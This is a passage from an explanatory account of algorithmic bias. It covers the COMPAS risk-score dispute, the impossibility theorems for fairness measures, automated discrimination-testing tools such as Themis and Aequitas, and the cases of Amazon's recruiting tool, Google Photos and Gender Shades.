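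Flores and colleagues argued that different average scores are not evidence of bias. They applied the standard that psychologists use for educational tests, that a given score should mean the same thing for members of each group. Using ProPublica's data, they found that COMPAS roughly met this standard. Among people rated low risk, police rearrested 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants. The figures were 53% and 56% for medium risk, and 73% and 75% for high risk. COMPAS also ranked people about equally well within each race. A randomly chosen white defendant who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen white defendant who did not 69% of the time. For Black defendants, the figure was 70%.

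Some of their other criticisms were weaker. They objected that ProPublica had combined medium and high scores, and recommended counting only high scores as a flag. When they did so, the false positive rates fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white ones. The gap narrowed in percentage points, but the ratio grew from about two to nearly three. Larson and colleagues had already run the same check, with similar results.

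They also complained that ProPublica had studied people awaiting trial, when Northpointe had developed the scales for people on probation or parole. But Broward's judges were receiving these scores at bail hearings, so people awaiting trial were the ones the scores could harm. The complaint seems to apply more to the county's use of the scales than to ProPublica's analysis.

They were right to criticize one statistical claim. Larson and colleagues had concluded that the score performed differently by race partly because high-risk white defendants were 3.61 times as likely to reoffend as low-risk ones, while for Black defendants the ratio was 2.99. The p-value for this difference was just under 0.06, above the usual 0.05 threshold. This is weak evidence, especially in a sample of more than 10,000 people, where even trivial differences can reach that threshold.

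Everyone in the dispute had relied on data with a mistake in it. In 2019 the economist Matias Barenstein showed in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that ProPublica had correctly dropped non-reoffenders it could not follow for two years, but had kept reoffenders it could not follow for that long. The sample therefore contained too many reoffenders, which raised the calculated two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

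ProPublica's main finding holds despite this mistake. The false positive rate depends only on people who did not reoffend, and ProPublica had selected those correctly. The false negative rates barely changed, because the extra reoffenders had scores similar to those of the other reoffenders. The mistake helped Northpointe's case more. If both error rates stay the same and the reoffending rate falls to 36.2%, the share of flagged people who reoffended drops from 61% to about 52%. COMPAS was therefore less reliable on this measure, which Northpointe preferred, than either side had thought.

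More fundamentally, all these figures measure arrests, which Suresh and Guttag warned are a poor stand-in for crime. Flores and colleagues write that different rearrest rates reflect defendants and the justice system, not bias in the test. That is true of a test that predicts arrests, but not necessarily of one that judges read as predicting crime. No regression on ProPublica's data can show whether Broward's police arrested Black people more readily.

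### Why both sides could be right

COMPAS could be about equally reliable for both races and still wrongly flag twice as many innocent Black defendants, because the two groups had different reoffending rates. The following equation connects the measures:

*FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)*

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. *FPR* is the false positive rate. *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend, which is the measure Northpointe preferred. *FNR* is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the program misses.

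The equation holds however the program works, because it follows from counting people. Reoffenders make up a share *p* of the group, and the program flags a share *1−FNR* of them, so correctly flagged people make up *p × (1−FNR)* of the group. For each of them there are *(1−PPV)/PPV* wrongly flagged people. Multiplying the two gives the wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group, and dividing by *1−p* gives them as a share of the non-reoffenders.

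Suppose a program assesses two groups of 6,000 people each. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags as likely to reoffend do so (a PPV of 0.6), so it meets Northpointe's standard. It also misses 35% of reoffenders in each group (an FNR of 0.35). The base rate of reoffending is 0.5 in one group and 0.4 in the other.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 3,000 | 2,400 |
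| Reoffenders flagged (65%) | 1,950 | 1,560 |
| Everyone flagged | 3,250 | 2,600 |
| Wrongly flagged (40% of these) | 1,300 | 1,040 |
| Non-reoffenders | 3,000 | 3,600 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

The first group's false positive rate is 14 points higher, though the program judges its members by the same standard. More of its members reoffend, so the program flags more of them. If 40% of all flags are wrong, more flags also mean more wrong flags, and the group has fewer non-reoffenders to receive them.

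Equalising the false positive rates while keeping the PPV at 0.6 would make the false negative rates diverge. To raise the second group's false positive rate to 43%, the program would have to flag 97.5% of that group's reoffenders while still flagging only 65% of the first group's. A real program is unlikely to achieve this, and few people would consider the result fair.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) that if base rates differ between groups and predictions are imperfect, a program with equal positive predictive values across the groups cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates.

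Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related theorem the same year in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. (Mullainathan had also co-written the résumé study.) Their theorem applies to scores that are probabilities, with no cut-off. They require calibration, meaning that of the people in each group who score 30%, for example, 30% reoffend. They also require that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders do too.

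The core of the proof is short. Let *x* be the average score of reoffenders and *y* that of non-reoffenders. In a calibrated system, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

*p × x + (1−p) × y = p*, which rearranges to *y = p/(1−p) × (1−x)*.

This equation has to hold for both groups with the same *x* and *y*. If the groups' base rates differ, *p/(1−p)* differs too, and the equation can hold for both only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which would mean the program predicts perfectly who will reoffend.

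These theorems explain only part of the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found. If COMPAS had had its whole-sample PPV and false negative rate for both races, the different base rates alone would have produced false positive rates of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, a gap of 16 points. The actual gap was 21 points. The rest arose mostly because COMPAS flagged 72% of Black reoffenders but only 52% of white ones. Such a difference is common when officials apply one cut-off to two groups and one group tends to score higher.

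The mathematics also does not show which measure matters most. A judge deciding how far to trust a high score will care about the PPV, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend will care about the false positive rate, which is the risk that such a person is wrongly labeled. There are many other measures. Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out*, links measures of inputs to disparate treatment and measures of outputs to disparate impact, and lists at least seven output measures.

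The choice also depends on what happens to the people a program flags. If a high score leads to drug treatment, missing someone who needs it may be the worse error, but if it leads to jail, a person wrongly flagged loses their freedom. Broward and Wisconsin used the same scores for different decisions, so the same error rates could be tolerable in one place and unacceptable in the other.

### What happened to COMPAS

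The main legal challenge was already under way when ProPublica published. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge had sentenced Eric Loomis, who was charged with driving a stolen vehicle and fleeing police, to eight years and six months. The judge cited COMPAS in describing Loomis as a high risk to the community. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because he could not examine COMPAS's secret formula. He also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account.

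The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against the defendant in *State v. Loomis* in July 2016. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to let the scores determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports containing a score to warn judges, among other things, that the formula is secret and that studies have questioned whether such scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk. The court cited ProPublica's analysis, which had appeared less than two months earlier. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

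A written warning may do little to help a judge who cannot see the formula and cannot tell how far to discount a score. The ban on letting a score determine a sentence is also hard to enforce, because a judge can list other reasons. Zilly's judge was unusually frank about the difference the score had made.

The court held that using sex in the risk assessment served accuracy and was not discriminatory. Data from Broward County show why including sex might improve accuracy. Larson and colleagues found that 61% of the men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of the women. For a score to indicate the same risk for both sexes, it may therefore have to rate a man and a woman with the same record differently. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward did not use it.

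Northpointe and two sister companies rebranded together as equivant in 2017, so there is little reason to think Northpointe was trying to escape the controversy. The company continued to defend COMPAS, which remained in use after the dispute. New York's parole board was still considering COMPAS scores in the 2020s. It is unclear how many courts and prisons still use the program in late 2026.

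## The first automated tests for individual discrimination, 2015–2019

ProPublica could study COMPAS only after judges had been using its scores for years. From 2015, software engineers built tools to find discrimination before software was released, the way developers look for other bugs. Brun and Meliou compared fairness to security in *Software Fairness* (2018), because developers have to test for security too, since good design doesn't prevent every fault. Galhotra and colleagues thought Amazon would surely have preferred to test its software for racial bias before using it.

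### FairTest and correlations in existing data

Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues (2015) built *FairTest* for developers who already have records of their users and of what a program decided about them. One of their motives was a pricing scheme at Staples, an office-supplies chain. In 2012 the *Wall Street Journal* found that Staples often offered online discounts to customers within about 20 miles of a rival's store. Poorer customers tended to live farther from those stores and so paid more, although the pricing program did not use their incomes.

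FairTest searches for what Tramèr and colleagues call association bugs. These are statistically significant links, within a recognisable group of users, between a protected attribute and the program's output that no acceptable factor explains.

The program first splits the records in half and searches one half for groups of users in which the link is strong. It tries dividing the users by each attribute, such as state or age, and keeps the division that produces the strongest average link within the resulting groups. It then divides each of those groups the same way, stopping by default after five divisions or when a group falls below 100 people. This search will turn up some strong links by chance, so FairTest checks every group again in the other half of the records. The more groups it checks, the stronger the evidence it requires.

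Tramèr and colleagues simulated a pricing scheme like Staples' for about a million users based on census data. Nationally, 6% of people earning under $50,000 and 6% of people earning more paid the higher price, so a developer who checked only the national totals would have found no income disparity. But among white Californians, 8% of the lower-income group and 4% of the higher-income group paid the higher price, and among Black men in New York, 4% and 1% did.

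FairTest also tested its search on artificial data with planted disparities of known size. The search consistently found strong disparities, even when they affected only a few hundred people, and reported none that had not been planted. It often missed weak disparities in small groups, where there was too little evidence.

The requirement that no acceptable factor explains the link can change a test's result. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, appeared to favour men in graduate admissions. In the half of the data that FairTest used for checking, Berkeley admitted 48% of the men and 32% of the women. When Tramèr and colleagues set FairTest to compare only applicants to the same department, the overall difference was no longer significant. The one department with a significant gap admitted 85% of its female applicants and 63% of its male ones. The university-wide gap arose because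 women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

FairTest can't determine whether an explanation justifies a disparity, and Tramèr and colleagues leave that judgment to policy. If the developer chose to enter the concentration of Amazon Prime members as an explanatory factor, some or all of the racial gap in same-day delivery might disappear from the report.

The explanation for a program's errors sometimes suggests a repair. Tramèr and colleagues trained a program to predict hospital visits and found that it made larger errors for older patients. These errors were concentrated among low-confidence predictions, so the researchers suggested that an insurer could adjust premiums only for patients with high-confidence predictions, about half of the total.

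### Why Galhotra and colleagues wanted cause

A correlation between a program's decisions and a protected attribute doesn't show whether the program used that attribute. The imaginary bank's postcode rule ignored the applicant's group but produced a gap between groups, while its income rule used the group but produced no gap.

A paired test can show whether an attribute such as race changes a decision. Galhotra and colleagues wanted to be able to report, for example, that changing only the applicant's race alters the decision for 13% of possible applicants. Tramèr and colleagues had already pointed out a limitation of this approach. Invented profiles of rich and poor customers would not have exposed the bias in Staples's pricing unless the tester had built in the link between income and address.

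Paired tests also don't need an oracle, a source of correct answers to compare with the program's output. Supplying one is normally among the most laborious parts of software testing. A paired test only checks whether the program's two answers match, so a computer can write, run and mark thousands of them without human help.

People still have to decide what counts as fair. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) describes choosing a fairness oracle as difficult, because different measures suit different uses. Galhotra and colleagues let the user of their tool, Themis, choose which attributes should not affect the output, since not every difference in output is a fault. A program that identifies cats should discriminate between cats and dogs, and a lender may want income to matter.

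### How Themis works

Angell, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Themis*, demonstrated the second version of the tool on a short loan program that follows these rules:

| Income | Green or orange applicants | Applicants of other races |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $50,000 | Deny | Approve |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | Approve | Deny |
| Over $100,000 | Approve | Approve |

The user starts by writing an input schema, which lists every attribute the program takes and the values each can have. Themis handles only categories, so the user must sort ages and incomes into bands. The user also names the attributes to test and sets a confidence level and a margin of error.

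Themis then generates an applicant by picking a value for each attribute at random, with every value equally likely. Suppose the applicant is green and has an income below $50,000, and the program refuses the loan. Themis changes only the race. The program also refuses an orange applicant but approves a blue one, so Themis counts the original applicant as a discriminatory instance and generates another. If the program had given the same answer for every race, Themis would have counted the applicant as passing.

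For race, Themis reported a causal discrimination score of 66.9%. If the three income bands are equally likely, the exact score is two thirds, because race affects the loan decision in two of the three. The gap in loan rates between races is zero, because each race gets loans in two bands.

Themis caches each result so that the program under test never has to process the same applicant twice. A test of race often needs the same applicants as a test of race and sex together, and the group and causal scores often share applicants too.

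After each applicant, Themis also checks whether it has seen enough. It stops when

*z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*r*) < *ε*

where *r* is the number of applicants it has invented, *p* is the share of them that were discriminatory instances, and *ε* is the margin of error. The confidence level determines *z*, which is about 2.58 for 99%. Suppose 11% of applicants so far have been discriminatory instances and the user wants a margin of 5 percentage points. Rearranging the formula gives

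*r* > 2.58² × 0.11 × 0.89 / 0.05² ≈ 260.

Each of these applicants needs at least two runs of the program, so the test takes 520 runs or more. The formula doesn't include the number of possible applicants, so Themis can test programs with too many possible inputs to try them all. Narrowing the margin from 5 points to 1 would take 25 times as many applicants, or about 6,500.

The rule works badly for rare discrimination. Until Themis finds a discriminatory instance, *p* and the formula's margin are both zero, so the test would end after one applicant. Galhotra and colleagues therefore require a minimum number of samples, but even 100 applicants with no discriminatory instance are weak evidence of fairness. A program with a true score of 4.5% would produce that result about once in a hundred attempts.

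### Pruning

Themis can also search for attributes that the user did not think to test. The user sets a threshold, and Themis looks for every set of attributes whose score exceeds it. With 13 attributes there are 8,191 possible sets, and with 20 there are more than a million.

Themis tests single attributes first, then pairs, then larger sets. If the causal score for race alone exceeds the threshold, Themis skips every larger set that includes race. Those sets must also exceed the threshold, because adding an attribute can never lower the score. For example, the score for race and age counts everyone whose decision changes when the tester alters race, age or both, so it includes everyone counted in the score for race alone.

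Splitting groups into smaller ones cannot narrow the gap between the highest and lowest approval rates. If a tester splits each racial group by age, the racial group's approval rate is a weighted average of the rates of its age groups. At least one age group must therefore have a rate at least as high as that of the whole racial group, and at least one must have a rate at least as low.

Galhotra and colleagues report that pruning cut the number of tests by an average factor of 148 for causal scores and 2,849 for group scores. A few very large savings dominate these averages. One search for group discrimination shrank from 7,033,150 tests to 672, while three others shrank by about a third or less. The geometric means, which are less affected by extreme cases, are 26 and 151. Pruning helps most when a program discriminates heavily, because its scores then exceed the threshold early and Themis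 can skip more sets.

### What Themis found

Galhotra and colleagues tested Themis on classifiers trained on two public datasets that later researchers also used. The Adult dataset comes from the US census and lists attributes such as education, occupation, race and sex for about 45,000 people. A classifier trained on it predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The German Credit dataset describes 1,000 people and labels each a good or bad credit risk. It does not record race, and it combines sex with marital status. Researchers used the resulting classifiers only for testing, and nobody used them to make decisions about people.

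The team tested 20 versions of eight systems. Other researchers had designed four of these systems to avoid discrimination, and Galhotra and colleagues trained each of them three times, to be fair on sex or on race, which made 12 versions. The other eight versions came from four ordinary learning methods, each trained on both datasets. These are some of the results for the census data:

| Classifier | Race, group | Race, causal | Sex, group | Sex, causal |
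|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree built to be fair on sex | 36.55% | 38.40% | 0.52% | 11.27% |
| Decision tree built to be fair on race | 2.28% | 1.78% | 5.84% | 5.80% |
| Naive Bayes built to be fair on race | 0.08% | 0.08% | 35.20% | 34.50% |
| Logistic regression built to be fair on race | 2.10% | 1.13% | 8.90% | 7.20% |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.02% | 2.80% | <0.01% | <0.01% |

The first decision tree is the best evidence for using paired tests. By the group measure it was almost perfectly fair on sex, yet changing only the sex flipped 11.27% of its decisions. These figures imply that about 5.9% of decisions flipped in favour of one sex and 5.4% in favour of the other, so the two nearly cancelled out. Galhotra and colleagues describe the 11% as a share of individuals, but it is a share of possible attribute combinations, because Themis generated the inputs at random. Many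 of those combinations may describe nobody in the census.

This tree was also the only system whose original code the team could not obtain, so they rewrote it and checked that its results were consistent with the published ones. The scores are therefore evidence about the design and, less directly, about the software its inventors had tested.

Training the tree to be fair on sex seems to have made it much worse on race. Its causal score for race was 38.40%, while no ordinary classifier exceeded 2.80%. The naive Bayes classifier discriminated a great deal on sex but hardly at all on race. A developer who tests only the attribute that the classifier was designed to protect would miss both problems.

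A high causal score in a classifier built to be fair can result from its intended design. The designers of such classifiers usually aimed for similar approval rates across groups, and Brun and Meliou explain why this can conflict with identical treatment of individuals. If members of one race have lower incomes on average, a bank that approves the same share of each race has to lend to some members of the poorer group at incomes for which it refuses members of the other. Its classifier will then fail a paired test. This doesn't justify the tree's score on race, however, since that version wasn't designed to equalise anything by race.

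In the study's most dramatic result, changing a person's country of birth, race or both flipped 98.1% of one classifier's decisions. Galhotra and colleagues cite this figure in their abstract as a failure of techniques for removing discrimination, but the classifier was an ordinary one, built without those techniques.

The 98.1% figure is also hard to reconcile with Galhotra and colleagues' other results. Changing race alone flipped only 0.05% of the same classifier's decisions. Changing both race and country of birth is equivalent to changing one and then the other, so a decision that flips must flip at one of the two steps. If changing race almost never flips it, country alone should account for nearly all of the 98.1%. But Galhotra and colleagues do not include country alone in their list of attributes on which this classifier scored at least 5%. The 98.1% is at best evidence about country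 of birth, and it would be wrong to cite it as evidence of racial bias.

Some of the scores also appear to contradict the theorem that a group gap can't exceed the causal score. In seven of the comparisons, including most of those in the middle three rows of the table, the measured group score is higher than the causal score. With two groups, the theorem holds because if each green applicant is paired with an otherwise identical purple applicant, the groups' approval rates can differ only because of pairs that get different decisions. The gap therefore can't be larger than the share of such pairs, which is the causal score.

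Sampling error probably explains this. The largest excess is 1.7 points, for the logistic regression on sex. Galhotra and colleagues don't give a margin of error for these scores, but they used a margin of 5 points in their pruning experiment. When they measured the first decision tree's causal score on race a second time, they got 36.6% instead of 38.40%, a difference of 1.8 points. Measured group scores also tend to be too high, because Themis subtracts the lowest measured rate from the highest, and chance errors are likely to raise the highest and reduce the lowest. These results don't refute the theorem, but they show that differences of a point or two in this table mean very little. The tree's gap between 11.27% and 0.52% is far too large to be noise of this kind.

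### Aequitas and the search nearby

Random testing works well for estimating how common discriminatory instances are, but it collects them slowly. If only one input in 300 is discriminatory, Themis must test 300 inputs on average to find one. *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) introduced Aequitas, a tool that searches for more discriminatory instances close to those it has already found.

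The idea depends on robustness, which means that a small change to an input rarely changes a classifier's output. Suppose a classifier predicts a high income for a 40-year-old man and a low one for an otherwise identical woman. It will probably make the same two predictions if both are 41, which gives a second case of discrimination.

Aequitas begins with a global search much like that of Themis. It draws random inputs, tries every value of the protected attribute for each, and keeps the discriminatory instances. If 1% of all inputs are discriminatory, 1,000 draws will almost certainly include at least one.

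In the local search that follows, Aequitas takes one of these instances, picks an attribute that is not protected, and moves its value up or down by one. It runs a paired test on the new input, records the result and takes another step from there. Udeshi and colleagues tried three versions:

- The random version chooses both the attribute and the direction by chance throughout.
- The semi-directed version learns directions. If raising a person's age produces a discriminatory instance, it becomes slightly likelier to raise age again, and if not, slightly less likely.
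- The fully directed version also learns which attributes to change, and returns more often to those that have produced discriminatory instances.

The learning is gradual. In the experiments, each result shifted a probability by 0.001, so a direction that started at 50% would need 100 successes in a row to reach 60%.

Udeshi and colleagues tested Aequitas on six classifiers trained on the Adult data, with sex as the only protected attribute. One was a version of the support vector machine (SVM), a standard type of classifier, that other researchers had designed to be fair. The first two columns of figures below show how many of the generated inputs were discriminatory. The last two show the estimated share among all possible inputs, before and after they retrained the classifier.

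| Classifier | Random search | Aequitas, fully directed | All inputs, before | All inputs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair SVM | 3.45% | 70.32% | 3.86% | 2.89% |
| Ordinary SVM | 0.18% | 1.22% | 0.33% | 0.12% |
| Neural network | 0.35% | 2.90% | 0.39% | 0.28% |
| Random forest | 8.34% | 34.98% | 8.84% | 6.68% |
| Decision tree | 0.49% | 6.65% | 0.48% | 0.03% |
| Ensemble | 8.23% | 37.90% | 7.73% | 6.06% |

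Aequitas did better than random search on every classifier, by a factor of 9.6 on average and 20.4 for the fair SVM. It was also faster, with its fully directed version taking 208 seconds to find 10,000 discriminatory instances in the neural network, compared with 6,157 seconds for random search.

Aequitas deliberately searches where discrimination is common, so its 70.32% success rate on the fair SVM is a poor measure of how widespread the problem is. Separate random sampling put the estimate for all inputs at 3.86%, which is still more than ten times the figure for the ordinary SVM. Udeshi and colleagues, like Galhotra's team, therefore found that a classifier designed to be fair did worse on a paired test than an ordinary one.

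Robustness is a more plausible assumption for some attributes than for others. A person of 41 resembles a person of 40, but the Adult data also contain categories such as occupation. If a developer has coded occupations as numbers, adding one to the code may change the occupation from farmer to lawyer. Still, the results suggest that the assumption held often enough to be useful on these data.

Udeshi and colleagues also used the discriminatory instances to repair the classifiers. They added some of these instances to the training data, retrained the classifier, and estimated the share of discriminatory inputs. If the share had fallen, they tried a larger batch, and they stopped when it no longer fell. The share dropped by 43.2% on average. Most of that average comes from the decision tree and the ordinary SVM, which had little discrimination to begin with. In the three classifiers with the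 most discrimination, the share fell by only about a quarter.

Another difficulty with retraining is that each added instance needs a label, and the classifier has just given two different answers for the same person. Udeshi and colleagues suggest letting several classifiers vote, but the vote may confirm the bias if they all learned from the same biased records. The researchers also do not report whether the repaired classifiers still predicted income as accurately as before.

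### Symbolic execution

Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues at IBM Research in India instead adapted symbolic execution, an established method for testing ordinary programs, in *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (2018). They published a conference version, *Black box fairness testing of machine learning models*, in 2019.

Symbolic execution tries to send the program down a new path with each test, whereas random testing might try hundreds of applicants who all follow the same path. For the short loan program above, the testing tool might start with a green applicant who earns $60,000. The program checks whether the applicant is either green or orange, then whether the income is over $50,000, and approves the loan. The tool records both conditions and reverses the second. A constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a list of conditions, then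 produces an applicant who is green or orange and earns $50,000 or less. The tool runs the program on that applicant and repeats the process.

A neural network has no such list of readable conditions, so Agarwal and colleagues use LIME, a tool that explains single predictions. LIME makes many small changes to an input, observes how the classifier responds, and fits a simple model that imitates the classifier near that input. Here the simple model is a decision tree, whose branches take the place of the program's conditions. The method does not require access to the classifier's internals, but the tree is only an approximation, so each condition has a confidence attached.

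The search starts from real training records. Agarwal and colleagues sort these into four clusters of similar records and take from each cluster in turn, so that the early tests are varied. For each record they try every value of the protected attribute. What happens next depends on the result:

- If the decision changes, the tool searches nearby. It reverses a condition with low confidence and keeps the others. Such a condition probably has little influence on the decision, so the new input is likely to be discriminatory as well.
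- If the decision stays the same, the tool can explore farther away. It reverses a condition with high confidence, which is more likely to lead to a part of the classifier that it hasn't tested.

The tool always tries inputs from the nearby search first, then training records, and explores farther away only when it has nothing else to run.

Agarwal and colleagues compared their method with Themis on logistic regression models, using up to about 1,000 inputs for each of 12 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. On average, 30.3% of their method's inputs were discriminatory, compared with 6.4% for Themis. They describe this as 3.72 times more, meaning 4.7 times as many. The difference was greatest for sex in the Adult data, where their method found 462 discriminatory inputs and Themis found one. Themis did better only on a fraud-detection dataset, where it found three and the new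 method found none.

Nearly all of the improvement came from searching nearby. The results reported by Agarwal and colleagues add up to 3,638 discriminatory instances, of which the nearby search found 3,575, training records supplied 59, and exploration farther away found four. Exploration was rarely used because it came last in the queue. When they gave it priority and switched off the nearby search, it did well on a car-rental dataset but produced almost no inputs on two others. Exploration, the part of their method most like classic symbolic execution, therefore contributed very little to the main result, which relies on much the same insight as Aequitas. They did not compare their tool with Aequitas.

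A smaller experiment by Agarwal and colleagues may matter more for anyone using these scores to judge a real system. They switched off both kinds of search and compared training records with random inputs on four datasets. In all four, discriminatory instances were more common among the training records. For the version of the credit data that Galhotra and colleagues had used, they found 56 discriminatory instances among 500 training records and 25 among 500 random inputs. A causal discrimination score over all possible inputs would therefore have understated how often these classifiers discriminated for people like those in the data.

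They also found that the Themis code generated duplicate tests and counted them in its results, so they removed the duplicates before the comparison. Duplicates distort a count of distinct discriminatory instances, but they do little harm to an estimate of a share, since random draws can legitimately repeat.

The two newer teams judged their tools mainly by that count, and a higher count is not obviously better. Having many instances helps with retraining, but a thousand instances around one imaginary applicant may all come from a single fault, and a tool that concentrates on similar applicants could miss a different fault elsewhere. A regulator who wants to know how many people a program affected, as the Commission did at St George's, needs an estimate across all applicants, and Themis comes closer to providing that.

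Symbolic execution was also slow on larger systems. *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (2022) calls it inefficient for complex deep-learning systems because constraint solvers need so much computation to produce each test. Researchers testing neural networks increasingly replaced the solver with gradients, which show how a small change to each input would affect the network's output.

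## Amazon's recruiting tool and face recognition, 2015–2026

Brun and Meliou wanted developers to look for discrimination before they released their software. Amazon's engineers found it in 2015 in an experimental program that scored job applicants, but never found a reliable way to fix it. Companies that made image software mostly left customers and outside researchers to discover such problems, while police and shops were already using face recognition to identify suspects.

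### The recruiting tool

Amazon started the project in 2014, shortly before a hiring spree that more than tripled its workforce. A team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, was set up to build software that would search the web for promising candidates and score them from one to five stars. One person familiar with the work told Reuters that managers wanted to put in 100 résumés, get back the top five and hire those people (Dastin, 2018, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*).

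The team built 500 models, each for a particular type of job and location, and taught each one to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés, which covered ten years and came mostly from men. The models learned to give little weight to skills that most applicants listed, such as the ability to write code, presumably because such skills don't help tell applicants apart. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". They penalised the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges. The result resembles the program of Barocas and Selbst's imaginary employer.

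The engineers edited the models to treat these terms as neutral, but Dastin's sources said the models could still find other ways to discriminate. A person reviewing the vocabulary might notice "women's", but would probably not pick out "executed" from 50,000 terms. Many words that each reveal a little about an applicant's sex can together reveal a lot. Neutralizing a few obvious ones therefore has the same weakness as deleting the sex column from a table, because the remaining data can still reveal sex. Dwork and colleagues described this problem as redundant encoding.

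A shortage of résumés from women would not necessarily have produced the penalty. If 900 men and 100 women had applied and Amazon had hired 10% of each, "women's" would have been about as common on the résumés of those it hired as on those of the people it rejected. Nothing in that data would have led a program trained to separate the two groups to penalise the word. The program would have learned a penalty if Amazon had hired women at a lower rate than men, or if the engineers had trained it to find résumés that resembled those of past candidates, because few of those contained the word.

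In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Goodman favours the explanation based on resemblance. She argues that software that looks for résumés like those it learned from is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the existing workforce. Dastin's account fits either explanation. If the program was learning from biased decisions, adding more women's résumés would not have helped, as in Suresh and Guttag's example of the two engineers.

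The evidence for this case is thin. It comes from five people who spoke to Reuters anonymously and gave no figures for how much the word "women's" lowered a score or how many women it affected. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The sources said recruiters had looked at them but had not relied solely on the rankings. A recruiter who looks at a list of recommended candidates may well be influenced by it, but there is no way to tell whether any woman lost a job as a result.

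Poor performance also contributed to the project's end. According to Dastin's sources, the models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and their results were almost random. The sources presumably meant that the scores had little to do with ability, since random scores would not have favoured men. By early 2017, more than a year after noticing the bias, Amazon had disbanded the team because executives had lost hope for the project. If the tool had been good at finding engineers, Amazon might have kept trying to fix it.

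Amazon kept a much weaker version of the tool for simple chores such as removing duplicate profiles. One of Dastin's sources said the company had also formed a new team in Edinburgh to try automated screening again, with a focus on diversity. Goodman told Reuters it could be very difficult to sue an employer over such a tool because applicants might never know the employer had used one. Applicants have since sued over other hiring software.

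### Google Photos

Google's Photos app, released in May 2015, labelled the people, places and things in users' pictures to make them searchable. Within a couple of months, Jacky Alciné, a software developer, found that it had labelled photos of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". A Google executive told him on Twitter that this was "100% not OK", according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*.

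Two former Google employees later blamed the training data, which contained too few photos of Black people. They also said the company had not asked enough employees to try the feature before its release (*Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's*, The New York Times, 2023).

Google responded by stopping the app from labelling anything as a gorilla. Eight years later, New York Times reporters tested the app with 44 images and found that it still could not find gorillas, chimpanzees, baboons, orangutans or monkeys, though it recognised most other animals. Apple's app also failed to find these primates. Google told the reporters that the benefit of such labels did not outweigh the risk of harm. Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and later left, agreed with removing the gorilla label, at least for a while, because people seldom need to search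 for gorillas.

Blocking an offensive label stops the software from using it but does not make the software better at recognising Black people. A former Google employee told the reporters that years later, in internal tests, the company's Nest security camera also mistook some Black people for animals. Google fixed the camera before customers could use it. Facebook did not catch a similar fault before it reached users. In 2021 it asked people who had watched a video of Black men whether they wanted to "keep seeing videos about Primates" (Michigan Public, 2021).

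Nobody knows how often Google Photos made this mistake, since the only evidence is one user's pictures. Mitchell pointed out that with billions of users, even an error that affects one person in a billion will be noticed. Random testing like that done by Themis would probably miss an error that rare.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a more systematic test, examined three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph of their face. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, sold these programs to developers for use in their own apps. None of the companies reported in their documentation how accurate the programs were on existing tests of this task.

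Existing test sets contained few darker-skinned women. In IJB-A, a US government collection released in 2015 with photos of 500 public figures, about 80% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for the high share of women in their parliaments and for the range of skin colours.

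The researchers and a third annotator labelled each person's sex by name, title and appearance. A dermatologist made the final decision on skin type, using a six-point scale that doctors use to assess the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru counted the three lightest types as lighter and the other three as darker. They then ran the portraits through the three programs in April and May 2017 and calculated the share of each group that each program got wrong:

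| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

IBM's program misclassified about 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women and one of the 385 lighter-skinned men. Comparing men with women, or lighter-skinned with darker-skinned people, would have shown only part of the problem. Face++ made almost no mistakes on darker-skinned men, for example, so neither skin colour nor sex alone explains its results.

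The overall error rate depends heavily on who is in the test set. IBM's program would have had an overall error rate of about 5% instead of 12.1% if it had made errors at the same four rates on a test set with IJB-A's composition. A company could have reported 95% accuracy on such a set for a program that misclassified a third of darker-skinned women.

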